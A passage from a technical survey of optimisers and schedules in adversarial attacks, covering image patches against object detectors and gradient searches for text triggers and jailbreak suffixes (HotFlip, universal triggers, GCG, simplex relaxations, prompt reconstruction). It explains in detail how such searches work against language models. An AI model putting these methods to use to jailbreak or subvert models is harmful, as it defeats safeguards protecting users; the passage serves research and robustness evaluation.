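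An 84-pixel square fits into a 224-pixel image in $141^2 = 19{,}881$ positions. Dutta and Zhang report that searching them accounts for most of the extra running time, and that trying fewer would reduce it. Checking every fourth position in each direction would leave 1,296. Each position is scored without running the attack, so the chosen one is only a good guess at the best.

Lee and colleagues describe an earlier method by Rao and colleagues that optimises the patch's position while training a classifier to resist patches. They consider it impractical for object detectors, where the possible placements depend on where the objects are.

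### Plateau schedules

A plateau schedule cuts the learning rate when the loss has stopped falling. In the PyTorch library, it records the lowest loss so far and counts the epochs that don't improve on it by at least a small margin. When the count exceeds a limit called the patience, the schedule multiplies the learning rate by a fixed factor, often 0.1, and starts counting again. Auto-PGD's checkpoints serve a similar purpose, but unlike a plateau schedule, Auto-PGD also returns to the best point found so far.

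Patience limits the number of cuts in a run. With a patience of 50, each cut needs 51 epochs without improvement. The first epoch always counts as an improvement because there is no earlier loss to compare it with, so the earliest possible cuts come after epochs 52, 103 and 154. A fourth could come only after epoch 205, so a 200-epoch run has at most three. In general, a run of $T$ epochs with patience $P$ has at most $(T-1)/(P+1)$ cuts, rounded down.

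A 200-epoch run gets three learning rate cuts only if the loss never improves after the first epoch. If the loss keeps falling until epoch 100, only one cut is possible, after epoch 151. If it keeps falling until epoch 150, no cut occurs. A run that makes steady progress may therefore end at its initial learning rate, with the patch still fluctuating from batch noise. To guarantee a final phase with small steps, the attacker needs a shorter patience, a longer run or cuts at preset times.

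### Cuts at a saddle point

A schedule can also cut the learning rate too early. Huang and colleagues observed that a saddle point could make AdvPatch's plateau schedule reduce the rate drastically and leave the patch poorly optimised.

The earlier saddle, $J(u,v) = u^2 - v^2$, shows how this can happen. Optimisation starts at $u = 0$ and $v = 10^{-6}$, with one raw-gradient update per epoch, a learning rate of 0.05, and $v$ limited to between $-1$ and $1$. Each update multiplies $v$ by 1.1, so at a constant learning rate $v$ reaches 1 after 145 epochs. However, $J$ falls by less than 0.0001 in total during the first 96. If smaller improvements do not count, a schedule with a patience of 50 cuts the rate to 0.005 after epoch 52, when $v$ is about 0.00014, although $J$ is falling faster with each update. Each update then multiplies $v$ by only 1.01. Two more cuts follow, and after 200 epochs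 $v$ is still about 0.00025.

Adam would leave this saddle at once, because its steps do not shrink with the gradient. In a real patch run, which averages over random scenes, Adam can still be slow near a saddle because the average gradient there is small compared with the batch noise, and its step size depends on their ratio. Huang's group used Adam, so this may explain what they saw. But they did not measure the curvature of the loss, and noise alone could also have caused a flat stretch, in which case cutting the learning rate would have been right.

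Their replacement rule compares the mean loss $\ell_t$ of epoch $t$ with that of the previous epoch. It multiplies the learning rate by a decay factor if

$$\ell_t-\ell_{t-1} < \varepsilon_1 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\ell_t-\ell_{t-1}}{\ell_t} < \varepsilon_2 ,$$

with both thresholds set to 0.0001. As printed, the rule does the opposite of what they intended. If the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.4, both left-hand sides are negative and therefore below the thresholds, so the rule cuts the rate just when the attack is doing well. The formula probably lacks an absolute value around the difference, and anyone who wants to reuse it should check the released code.

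With the absolute value, the rule cuts the rate only if two successive losses are almost equal. For losses below 1, the second condition is stricter, so the first has no effect. The rule also has no patience period, so noise alone can trigger a cut. Suppose the loss is around 0.3 and noise shifts each epoch's mean by about 0.001. Two successive values then fall within the threshold in 1.7% of epochs if the loss is flat, and in 1.3% if it is falling by 0.001 per epoch. The rule would therefore cut the rate about once every 60 to 80 epochs whether or not the attack is making progress.

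The experiments do not show how much the new schedule helps by itself, because Huang and colleagues also reduced the size of the patch during optimisation from 0.2 to 0.15 of the length of the person's box. Together, the two changes lowered the mAP from 5.66% to 3.61% on YOLOv2, the detector they attacked, and the average mAP from 36.46% to 16.59% on seven other detectors. They varied the schedule alone only in a plot, for which they give no figures. They report that the schedule made the detection loss fall further and that adding the smaller patch improved the result again. However, they also credit a large patch for the improvement in the plot's caption, but a smaller one in the text.

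### Comparisons of optimisers

Huang's group also ran AdvPatch and their full method on YOLOv5 with five update rules each. The table shows the detector's mAP, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Update rule | AdvPatch | T-SEA |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 13.39% | 1.37% |
| Raw gradient | 20.39% | 1.66% |
| Sign with momentum | 11.91% | 1.43% |
| Sign | 8.47% | 1.62% |
| PGD | 13.58% | 1.60% |

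With AdvPatch, the plain sign rule was strongest and Adam was in the middle. With the full method, the five results were within 0.3 points of each other. PGD normally differs from the plain sign rule only in its random start, and in this experiment every patch started at random. The five-point gap between them under AdvPatch may therefore come from different settings or from chance, and so may the gap between Adam and the sign rule, which is no larger. Huang and colleagues do not give the learning rates, so the table cannot show which rule is best after tuning.

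Hingun and colleagues compared Adam with PGD under two patch attacks. RP2 tries to make the detector mislabel a sign, while DPatch targets the detector's whole training loss, including the loss on box position. They updated each patch, which was ten inches square, 1,000 times. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over 11 sign classes.

| Detector | RP2, Adam | RP2, PGD | DPatch, Adam | DPatch, PGD |
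|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 39.0% | 37.9% | 41.2% | 39.2% |
| YOLOF | 48.0% | 45.4% | 43.3% | 38.9% |
| DINO | 31.2% | 31.6% | 29.3% | 28.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, trained on DPatch | 2.3% | 1.8% | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| Faster R-CNN, trained on RP2 | 3.4% | 5.2% | 8.4% | 7.5% |
| YOLOF, trained on DPatch | 17.7% | – | 8.4% | 12.7% |

Adam did better than PGD in five of the six comparisons on ordinary detectors, but in only two of the five on detectors with adversarial training. Hingun's group chose DPatch with PGD for most of their experiments because it did consistently well against adversarial training. But the averages depend heavily on single classes. Adam's largest lead, 4.4 points on YOLOF with DPatch, comes mostly from pentagonal signs, where the success rate was 77.1% with Adam and 41.4% with PGD. Without this class, the smallest at 133 signs, the lead would be 1.3 points.

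The comparison used a single step size for each rule, 0.1 for Adam and 0.01 for PGD, and the group mentions no schedule. A pixel can therefore cross its full range in ten updates with Adam but needs 100 with PGD. It is unclear how much of any difference comes from the rule rather than the step size.

The loss made a bigger difference in another of Hingun's tests, which used a DINO detector with adversarial training and a patch large enough to cover the whole sign. On square signs, DPatch succeeded 63.9% of the time and RP2 only 7.4%. Both attacks could choose from the same patches, so RP2 missed much better ones. Hingun's group considers it possible that existing attacks find suboptimal patches and make detectors look safer than they are.

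Dutta and Zhang replaced Adam with a rule of their own, which changes the brightness of a pixel but not its hue. If $\bar g$ is the gradient averaged over the three colour channels and $s$ is the sensitivity described above, each channel's value $p$ becomes

$$p\,\Big(1-\frac{\alpha\,\bar g}{s}\Big).$$

All three channels change by the same factor, so a black pixel stays black whatever its gradient. With a factor of 1.1, for example, the colour $(0.6,\ 0.3,\ 0.1)$ becomes $(0.66,\ 0.33,\ 0.11)$.

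Dutta and Zhang tested both rules on an image classifier, Swin Transformer Base, with a patch covering 14% of the picture. Adam made the classifier choose the target class for every image, and the new rule did so for 99.4%. On a measure of similarity between the patch and the area it replaced, where 1 means identical, the new rule scored 0.970 and Adam 0.130. The new rule thus achieves its purpose with almost no reduction in success rate. The comparison is weak evidence about the optimisers, however. The new rule gives each pixel one degree of freedom instead of three, so it searches a smaller set of patches, and both success rates are too close to 100% to rank the two rules. They also do not report Adam's learning rate.

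Another test by Dutta and Zhang suggests that many attacks fail because they are stopped too early. With a smaller patch, covering 6% of the image, the success rate rose from 86.0% after 500 updates to 94.2% after 1,000 and 98.5% after 3,000. They also reset the step size and retry failed attacks up to three times, but do not report how many of the successes depend on these resets.

### Incremental patch generation

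Training a detector to resist adversarial patches requires many different patches, and optimising each from scratch on a large dataset is slow. Lee and colleagues instead generate a series of patches in one long run. They draw a sample of about 550 images and optimise the patch on it for 200 epochs with Adam, lowering the learning rate from 0.2 to 0.001. They then save the patch, draw a new sample, reset the learning rate to 0.2 and continue optimising from the saved patch.

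Each of the 23,453 images in the pool enters a sample independently with the same probability, so the sample size varies, typically by about 23 images either way.

On a YOLOv5 detector, this produced 25 patches in 112.55 hours, or about four and a half hours each. A single patch optimised on the whole pool took 49.40 hours and hid 66.9% of the objects, compared with an average of 60.0% for the 25 patches. Reducing the sample to 250 images cut the time per patch to about two hours and lowered the average only to 57.9%.

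These success rates count every object the detector misses, including those it would have missed anyway. It found only 59.6% of the objects in unaltered images (its recall). In a later test by the same group, random noise hid 52.5% of the objects and the optimised patches hid 62.1%. Optimisation therefore added only about ten points over random noise, which makes a seven-point difference between two methods larger than it first appears.

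Each reset works like a warm restart, except that the new images also change the loss. At a learning rate of 0.2, Adam can move a pixel through its full range in five updates, so the first few updates may erase much of the previous patch. That could help the run reach a different kind of patch, which is what Lee's group want. However, they did not test keeping the low learning rate and changing only the images, or starting each patch from noise. The gain in speed may come entirely from the smaller samples.

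Lee and colleagues argue that their patches cover a wider range of the detector's weaknesses, because the detector's internal responses to them are more spread out. Their training experiment gives this claim only limited support. Before training, the detector missed 62.1% of the objects when attacked. After training on 50 of these patches, it missed 16.2% when the same patches were present, but 58.8% when attacked again with new ones.

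### Recipes from 2025 and 2026

The table lists the settings of the four most recent methods discussed here. The last column shows whether the researchers, when describing their optimiser, support their choice with a comparison.

| Method | Optimiser | Initial rate | Schedule | Length | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagley and colleagues (2025) | Adam, AMSGrad variant | 0.03 | Plateau, patience 50 | – | None |
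| Lee and colleagues (2025) | Adam | 0.2 | Falls to 0.001, then resets | 200 epochs per sample | None |
| Dutta and Zhang (2025) | Hue-preserving gradient step | – | Up to three resets after failure | Up to 1,000 updates per image | With Adam, on one model |
| Bayer and colleagues (2026) | AdamW | 0.01 | Tenfold cut every 50 epochs | 150 epochs | None |

The three methods that use a form of Adam all optimise pixel values to hide objects from a YOLO detector, but their initial learning rates differ by up to a factor of 20 and each uses a different schedule. Without a comparison, nobody can tell whether these differences matter.

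Some settings are inherited from earlier work. Bagley and colleagues built on the method of Thys and colleagues and kept its smoothness weight. They also chose an old detector, YOLOv2, to make their results comparable with earlier ones. Keeping old settings for comparability is sensible, and a comparison that uses the same settings for every method is fair as long as they suit all the methods equally well. But a new penalty or a restriction on the patch changes the objective, so the best learning rate may change too.

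Other settings are carried over from neural network training and may serve no purpose for a patch. Bayer and colleagues use AdamW, a version of Adam that also pulls every value slightly towards zero at each update. This pull, called weight decay, keeps a network's weights small. In a patch, it pulls pixels towards black, and an attacker has no general reason to prefer darker patches. With PyTorch's default weight decay and a learning rate of 0.01, the pull is only 0.01% per update, but it adds up over thousands of updates wherever the gradient is small. Setting weight decay to zero would avoid the problem.

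AMSGrad, the Adam variant in Bagley's recipe, divides by the largest average of squared gradients so far instead of the current one. This divisor never falls, so a few very large gradients early in the run shorten all later steps. In ordinary Adam, their effect fades after roughly 1,000 updates, or 13 epochs with Huang's batches. A plateau schedule also only lowers the learning rate, so nothing in this recipe can lengthen the steps again if the run slows down too early.

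## Optimising text triggers

A trigger, like an adversarial patch, has to work on many inputs, so the attacker again minimises an average loss. Because tokens cannot change by small amounts, the attacker uses the gradient only to rank possible replacements, then tests the most promising ones.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

A language model represents each token by a vector, the token's embedding. Looking up an embedding in a table has no derivative, but a matrix multiplication gives the same result and is differentiable. Let $h_i$ be a one-hot vector with one entry for each token in the vocabulary, equal to 1 for the token at position $i$ and 0 for all others. Multiplying $h_i$ by the matrix of embeddings gives the embedding at position $i$. Backpropagation can therefore compute the derivative of $J$ with respect to every entry of $h_i$, including the entries for tokens that do not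 occur in the text.

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used these derivatives to attack text classifiers. Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ lowers one entry of $h_i$ from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. To first order, the attack loss changes by

$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial h_{i,b}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial h_{i,a}} = (e_b - e_a)\cdot g_i ,$$

where $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the two embeddings and $g_i$ is the gradient of $J$ with respect to the embedding at position $i$. The most negative value marks the most promising swap.

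One forward and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every single-token swap. A trigger with five positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 250,000 such swaps, and measuring each effect exactly would take a separate forward pass. The term for the current token $a$ is the same for all replacements at one position, so it matters only when the attacker compares swaps at different positions.

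### Errors in the estimate

Suppose each embedding has two coordinates, the gradient at the current token is $(1,\ -1)$, and the true change in the loss for a move $d$ in embedding space is

$$\Delta J = d_1 - d_2 + d_1^2 + d_2^2 .$$

The estimate contains only the linear part, $d_1 - d_2$. The two available replacement tokens are displaced from the current token by $(-2,\ 0)$ and $(-0.5,\ 0.5)$.

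| Move | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|
| $(-2,\ 0)$ | −2 | +2 |
| $(-0.5,\ 0.5)$ | −1 | −0.5 |

The estimate ranks the first token higher, but choosing it raises the loss by 2. The second token lowers the loss by 0.5, the most that any move could achieve. An attacker working on an image would take a shorter step in the first direction, but there may be no token a quarter of the way along. In this example, a swap helps only if the predicted fall is greater than the squared distance. The predicted fall grows in proportion to the distance, so the ranking tends to favour distant tokens, for which it is least accurate because the squared distance grows faster. The attacker therefore has to run the model on several of the best-ranked candidates and compare their measured losses.

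Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, measured how well the ranking works on a real model. They used it for feature visualisation, the search for a text that strongly activates a chosen direction among a model's internal values. For 50 directions, they drew random swaps from the 1,024 best-ranked tokens and recorded which ones raised the activation. Among these tokens, improvements were almost equally common at all ranks, but the largest were concentrated near the top. When they drew swaps from the whole vocabulary, well-ranked tokens improved the text more often than others. The ranking also undervalued some useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting. It is therefore useful for narrowing down a large vocabulary, but a poor guide to which of the remaining tokens is best.

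### Beam search over several changes

Changing one token is often not enough, and the best first change may not be part of the best combination. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore used beam search, which keeps the $b$ most promising partial solutions after each change and extends all of them. They recomputed the gradient after each change and scored a sequence by adding up the estimates for its changes. Making $r$ changes takes about $br$ forward and $br$ backward passes, or 50 of each with a beam of 10 and five changes. For a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, measuring every possible change in the same search would take 700,000 forward passes.

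The attack targeted a classifier that reads news items character by character and sorts them into four topics. The attacker could change up to 10% of the characters. Beam search fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the items, even when success required at least 90% confidence in the wrong topic. Greedy search, which keeps only one partial solution, did worse, especially when high confidence was required.

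### Universal triggers

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) applied the same estimate to triggers that work on any input from a dataset. The search has five steps.

1. Start with a neutral word, repeated to the chosen length of the trigger.
2. Add the trigger to a batch of inputs and average the gradient at each trigger position over the batch.
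3. At the first position, use the estimate to select the $k$ most promising replacements.
4. Run the model with each replacement and keep the few triggers with the lowest measured loss on the batch.
5. Extend these triggers in the same way at the next position. After the last position, start again with a new batch.

With 20 candidates and a beam of five, for example, the attacker compares 100 triggers at each position after the first.

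The best-known result is on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for which a model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second (entailment), contradicts it or does neither. Wallace and colleagues report in their abstract that triggers lowered accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.94% (the average of three models) to 0.55%. Each trigger was a single word placed before the second sentence. The paper's detailed results, for five words on each model, average 0.64% instead of 0.55%, a negligible difference.

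This result shows how fragile the models were, but it is little evidence of how well the search works, because an attacker who needs only one word can try the whole vocabulary. Wallace and colleagues also chose words without any gradient, using those most strongly associated with contradiction in the dataset. Three of these words lowered one model's accuracy on entailment pairs to between 1.45% and 3.77%.

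On contradiction pairs, the five best words lowered accuracy by an average of only 8 to 19 percentage points, depending on the model. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models predict entailment mainly when the two sentences share many words, an overlap that a fixed trigger cannot create. If so, a better search would not help much, because no good trigger exists.

Longer triggers were more effective against a classifier of film reviews, whose accuracy on positive reviews fell from 86.2% to 46% with one word, 29.1% with three and 13% with ten. In a test with five-word triggers, measuring the loss of more candidates at each position greatly improved the attack, as expected if the gradient-based estimate of the loss is unreliable. Beam search improved attacks on classifiers little or not at all, but it helped considerably when the trigger had to make a question-answering model give one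 particular answer.

Wallace and colleagues also tried taking a small gradient step in embedding space and then moving to the nearest real token. This converged more slowly, and a simple example suggests why. Suppose there are only two tokens, with one-dimensional embeddings 0 and 1, and the gradient always points towards 1. A step of 0.1 from 0 is still nearest to 0, so the attack returns to 0 on every step. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) describes a later method, PEZ, that avoids this problem. PEZ computes the gradient at the nearest token but applies it to a continuous point that it keeps between steps. In the example, that point reaches 0.6 after six steps, and the nearest token is then 1.

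### Greedy coordinate gradient search

Andy Zou and colleagues introduced greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG) in 2023 to attack chat models, but it can minimise any differentiable loss over a sequence of tokens. Each iteration works as follows.

1. Run one forward and one backward pass to estimate the effect of every single swap.
2. At each position, make a shortlist of the $k$ best-ranked tokens.
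3. Create $B$ candidate sequences. For each, choose a position at random and insert a random token from its shortlist.
4. Run the model on all $B$ candidates and continue from the one with the lowest loss.

GCG chooses positions at random instead of working from left to right, and continues from a single sequence. *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum* (Zhang and Wei, 2024) describes GCG as replacing the current sequence with the best candidate, even if that candidate has a higher loss. This can occasionally let the search leave a poor solution, but the attacker should store the best sequence found so far, as Auto-PGD does for images.

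Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, used GCG to reconstruct ordinary instructions, such as a request to describe how stars form. They had a model write 100 texts $d_1, \dots, d_{100}$ in response to an instruction, and then searched for the prompt $p$ that made those texts most probable:

$$J(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{100}\log P(d_i \mid p).$$

The resulting prompts were often gibberish to a human reader but had much the same effect on the model as the original. The starting point made a large difference. Melamed and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to guess each instruction from the texts. GCG starting from arbitrary tokens came closer to the original than GPT-4's guess did for only 54% of 100 instructions. Starting GCG from that guess instead gave a closer match than starting from arbitrary tokens for 90%. The search from arbitrary tokens therefore missed much better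 prompts, although it is unclear whether those runs had stalled or only needed more iterations.

### Local minima under single-token swaps

A sequence of tokens is a local minimum under single-token swaps if no replacement of a single token lowers $J$. Replacing two or more tokens at once may still lower it.

For example, suppose a trigger has two positions and the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B. The loss $J$ is 0.2 for AA, 0.5 for AB, 0.6 for BA and −0.3 for BB, and the model errs only where $J$ is negative. From AA, either single swap raises the loss, so a search that changes one token at a time and accepts only improvements stays at AA. Replacing both tokens at once gives BB, where the attack succeeds. The gradient at AA need not be zero, so its size cannot be used to identify AA as a local minimum.

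GCG can also stall when a single-token swap would lower the loss. Suppose a trigger has five places, the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, and each place has a shortlist of 100. The search tests 50 candidates per iteration and keeps the current trigger if none is better. If only one of the 500 shortlisted swaps lowers the loss, each iteration has a 9.5% chance of testing it, so the search needs about ten iterations on average. If the only improving token ranks 101st at its position, the search never tests it. A run without progress is therefore weak evidence of a local minimum, and confirming one would require testing all 250,000 single swaps.

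Testing more candidates or using longer shortlists helps if the search has overlooked a swap that lowers the loss. At a true local minimum, where no single-token swap lowers the loss, the attacker has to change several tokens at once, accept a temporary rise in the loss, or restart from a different trigger.

### What replaces the step size

The length of the shortlist partly determines how closely the search follows the gradient. A short list limits the search to the candidates with the best gradient scores, even when those scores are wrong. A list as long as the vocabulary makes the search random trial and error, in which the gradient has no effect. The number of candidates tested is set separately, and testing more makes each choice more reliable but uses more forward passes.

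The number of tokens changed per step is closer to a conventional step size. Changing several at once can help the search escape a local minimum, but it makes the gradient estimate of the change in loss less reliable, because the estimate adds up the swaps' individual effects and ignores their interactions. If two swaps each lower the loss by 0.3 but their interaction adds 0.8, making both raises the loss by 0.2. Testing all combinations is impractical, since a five-token trigger allows about $2.5\times10^{10}$ double swaps. An attacker could imitate a decaying step size by changing several tokens per step early in the run and only one later.

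To generate adversarial training text quickly for their news classifier, Ebrahimi and colleagues applied all the best-ranked character flips at once after one backward pass, accepting a weaker attack. The training reduced the success rate of the beam-search attack from 98.16% to 69.32%. They attribute the remaining vulnerability mainly to beam search being stronger than the attack used in training.

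### Momentum over token gradients

Zhang and Wei add momentum to GCG. Before making the shortlists, they replace the current gradient with a running average of gradients, in the same form as Adam's. Momentum affects only which swaps the attacker tests, and the measured loss still determines which one the search accepts.

In tests on chat models, momentum gave a small improvement when the attacker optimised a separate sequence for each input, but this improvement was roughly as large as the variation between repeated runs. The average improvement was larger when the attacker optimised one trigger for many inputs, although the results also varied more. Too much momentum reduced the benefit, and on one model it made the search on single inputs worse than using no momentum.

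This pattern is plausible. With a single input, the gradient has no sampling noise for averaging to reduce, and the average includes gradients computed for tokens that the search has since replaced. With many inputs, Zhang and Wei's search uses one at a time, so successive gradients can point in different directions. Averaging them gives a better estimate of what works for all the inputs, as it does for patches. However, their algorithm still makes the final choice among candidates using only the loss on the current input. Measuring the loss on a larger batch would make that choice less noisy but would need more forward passes.

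### Several searches in parallel

Running GCG twice from the same starting text can give different results, because it chooses positions and tokens at random. Ordinary PGD would give the same result both times. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times from each of two starting texts for 50 directions, mostly difficult ones. The median difference in final activation between the best and worst of three runs from the same text was 20% of the highest activation that any text in a large dataset had produced. In 62% of comparisons, starting from a text written by the model gave better results than starting from random tokens.

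Wallace and colleagues, by contrast, found that random restarts reached similar losses, and concluded that many effective triggers exist. The difference probably comes from the task. Many words can push a classifier towards the wrong answer, but an internal direction may respond to only a few tokens, which most runs may never find.

The benefit of parallel searches also depends on how separate the attacker keeps them. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) extended GCG into EPO, which searches for texts that both activate a chosen direction and read naturally. EPO maintains a population of texts with different trade-offs between these two aims. Cardoso and colleagues point out that because all the texts compete with one another, the population soon consists of minor variations of one text. In their comparison, GCG with six independent searches reached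 a higher activation than EPO on 63.2% of 486 directions. EPO's requirement that texts read naturally may explain part of that gap.

Cardoso's own method, ADAPT, keeps its texts in three groups that do not replace one another. It beat GCG on 70.4% of the directions, but it also starts from texts found by beam search and takes about half of its swaps from the model's predictions, so the comparison does not show how much the separate groups contributed. The gradient may matter less than GCG's design suggests. A beam search without gradients, which builds a text token by token, beat GCG on 43.6% of the directions, mostly in the model's later layers.

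### Token weights on a simplex

An attacker can blend tokens during the search instead of choosing between them. Each position has a weight $w_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and the model receives the weighted average of their embeddings, $\sum_v w_v e_v$. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so the set of all possible weights is a simplex. With three tokens, it is a triangle whose corners are the real tokens. The attacker can take small steps anywhere inside the simplex, and can therefore use the methods developed for images.

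*Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger et al., 2024) updates the weights with Adam and then projects them back onto the simplex. The projection subtracts the same number from every weight and sets negative results to zero, choosing the number so that the weights add up to 1. For example, using a raw-gradient step instead of Adam for simplicity, if the weights are $(0.5,\ 0.3,\ 0.2)$, the gradient is $(-1.5,\ -0.5,\ 1.5)$ and the step size is 0.2, the update gives $(0.8,\ 0.4,\ -0.1)$. Subtracting 0.1 from each weight and setting the negative result to zero gives $(0.7,\ 0.3,\ 0)$. The third token now has zero weight, though a later update could raise it again.

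Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*, use exponentiated gradient descent, which multiplies the weights instead of adding to them:

$$w_v' = \frac{w_v\,e^{-\alpha g_v}}{\sum_u w_u\,e^{-\alpha g_u}} .$$

The same example now gives about $(0.58,\ 0.29,\ 0.13)$. The weights stay positive and add up to 1 without a projection, but no token ever drops out. A token also needs time to become dominant. If 50,000 tokens start with equal weights, one of them must become 50,000 times as large as each of the others to reach a weight of one half. If its gradient is lower than the others' by 1 and the step size is 0.2, that takes about 54 updates.

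### The loss regained on rounding

The final trigger must consist of real tokens, so the attacker has to round the weights, usually by choosing the token with the largest weight at each position. The simplex includes the real tokens, so the lowest loss over all blends is never higher than the lowest loss over real tokens. Rounding a good blend therefore usually raises the loss.

Suppose three tokens have the one-dimensional embeddings 0, 1 and 0.5, and

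$$J(e) = (e-0.4)^2 - 0.1 .$$

A blend with weights 0.6 on the first token and 0.4 on the second has the embedding 0.4 and reaches the minimum, $J = -0.1$. Rounding selects the first token, for which $J = 0.06$, so the attack fails. The third token would have succeeded, with $J = -0.09$, but it had no weight in the blend. A better optimiser would not help, because the blend is already at the minimum.

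The attacker can reduce this gap by discouraging blends. Geisler and colleagues limit the quantity $1-\sum_v w_v^2$, which is zero for a single token and 0.5 for an equal mixture of two. They tighten this limit early in the run. After every update, they also round the weights to real tokens, measure the loss of those tokens and store the best sequence so far. If the best loss does not improve for some time, the search returns to the stored sequence. In one example, the number of tokens with a positive weight fell from about 65,000 to about 10 per position.

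Geisler and colleagues' attack matched GCG up to ten times faster, because one update needs far fewer forward passes than one GCG iteration. They attribute most of the gain over an earlier relaxation method to the choice of relaxation. The limit on blending tokens lowered the average loss further, but by less than the standard errors. Even with this limit, the search sometimes took many updates before rounding produced a better sequence.

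Biswas and colleagues add two terms to the loss, which they say concentrate the weights, and report that the largest weight at each position increased. As printed, one of the terms instead rewards evenly spread weights, so either the other term caused the increase or the experiments used a different sign. They also prove that their basic method converges, but only for smooth losses and without Adam, which they used in the experiments. The theorem applies to the blended tokens, so it does not bound the loss after rounding.

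Akar measures how much performance is lost by restricting the search to real tokens, by comparison with embeddings that can take any value. The result for these free embeddings is only an approximate upper bound on how well real tokens could do, because the search over them can also stall. When the goal was to make a model answer in German, real tokens already reproduced the intended behaviour almost perfectly, so free embeddings had little room to do better.

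### Warm restarts or a fixed rate

Geisler and colleagues vary the learning rate with cosine warm restarts, in which the rate repeatedly falls and jumps back up. They do not test this schedule separately. Biswas and colleagues report that a fixed rate worked best for their method in most settings, but give no results for other schedules. Their attack succeeded more often overall than their reimplementation of Geisler's on all five models they tested. Because the two attacks also used different updates and loss terms, this result is weak evidence for comparing the schedules.

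Both choices may be reasonable, because the two updates behave differently near a real token. When the gradients of two tokens differ by $D$, a small multiplicative update changes a weight $w$ by about $\alpha\,w(1-w)\,D$. The factor $w(1-w)$ is 0.25 when both tokens have equal weight and about 0.01 when one has 99%. The steps therefore shrink as the search settles on a token, even at a fixed learning rate. An additive Adam step does not shrink in this way, so the attacker has to reduce the learning rate.

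A disadvantage of the multiplicative update is that a position that has settled on the wrong token is slow to change. Reducing that token's weight from 99% to 50% takes 23 updates if $\alpha = 0.2$ and the gradients differ by 1 in the other token's favour. Decay matters less for both methods when the attacker rounds after every update, because the attacker keeps the best real sequence from the whole run and the final weights do not need to converge.

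### Reconstruction with a known answer

When an attack on a classifier fails, the attacker rarely knows whether a better input existed. Prompt reconstruction can remove this uncertainty, because the experimenter knows the original prompt. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, record the probabilities a model assigns to its next tokens after a hidden input, then search for an input that produces the same probabilities. Different inputs gave different probabilities in their experiments. The original input has a loss of zero, so a search that ends at a higher loss has missed a solution that exists.

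SODA computes the token weights from unrestricted variables $z_v$, as $w_v = e^{z_v}/\sum_u e^{z_u}$, so it needs no projection. It updates $z$ with Adam and then shrinks every variable slightly towards zero. This probably helps because it keeps the weights away from the corners of the simplex, where the gradient with respect to $z$ nearly vanishes. After every update, SODA rounds the weights and stops if the resulting tokens have a loss of zero.

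SODA has two ways to leave a local minimum. At regular intervals, it sets Adam's running averages to zero but keeps the current weights. At longer intervals, it also replaces $z$ with random values, which is in effect a random restart. The first reset lengthens the steps because SODA omits Adam's usual correction for averages that start at zero. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and a steady gradient, the first step after a reset is 3.2 times the learning rate. This ratio rises to about 6.6 by the twelfth update and is still 1.3 after 1,000 updates, so the reset acts much like a warm restart. Skapars and colleagues report that both the missing correction and the shrinking of $z$ were crucial to SODA's performance.

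The table shows how often SODA recovered a random input exactly, with every token in the right place.

| Model | 4 tokens | 6 tokens | 8 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, 33 million parameters | 99.4% | 95.9% | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| GPT-2, 85 million | 97.3% | 76.2% | 12.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 98.9% | 71.4% | 10.6% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 74.1% | 14.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

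On the TinyStories model, SODA recovered 79.5% of inputs of one to ten tokens, about four times as many as the best competing method with similar limits on computing time. The competing methods included GCG and PEZ. Vocabulary size seems to matter more than model size, as the two GPT-2 models gave similar results although one is about 18 times as large as the other. Qwen-2.5's vocabulary is three times as large as GPT-2's.

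The failures on longer inputs are failures of the search, because a perfect solution always existed. This conclusion would not hold if the attacker knew only the model's output text. Different inputs can produce the same text, so the search can reach a loss of zero and still return the wrong input. With only the text, SODA recovered at most 16.7% of inputs with fewer than four tokens, compared with 99.9% when it had all the probabilities for a single output token.

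## Comparing attacks and tuning them automatically

Many of the comparisons so far were hard to interpret because the attacks differed in more than the choice being tested, for example in their restarts or step sizes. Standard benchmarks remove some of these differences. Some researchers have used a search algorithm to choose the loss, optimiser and schedule.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

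A fair comparison of two attacks uses the same model, inputs, norm and budget $\epsilon$ for both. Each attack also gets the same number of passes through the network and the same tuning effort.

Two attacks that run for the same number of steps can use different numbers of passes through the model. A PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass, but an attack that averages several gradients or tries several step lengths needs more. Suppose attack A uses two passes per step and attack B uses ten. The table below uses invented numbers to show the model's robust accuracy under each attack.

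| Passes per image | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 52% (100 steps) | 56% (20 steps) |
| 1,000 | 50% (500 steps) | 51% (100 steps) |

If a paper compares the attacks at 100 steps each, B seems stronger, with 51% against 52%. But when both attacks use the same number of passes, A is stronger in both rows.

Tuning can also distort a ranking. Suppose ten settings each leave a true accuracy of 50%, and a tester measures each on a separate sample of 100 images. Chance gives each result a standard deviation of 5 points, so the lowest of the ten will be about 42% on average. The effect is smaller if all ten settings share the same images, because their results then rise and fall together. Testers can avoid the bias by tuning on one set of images and reporting results on another. Settings can also fit one model too closely, which only a test on other models can reveal.

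### AutoAttack's fixed defaults

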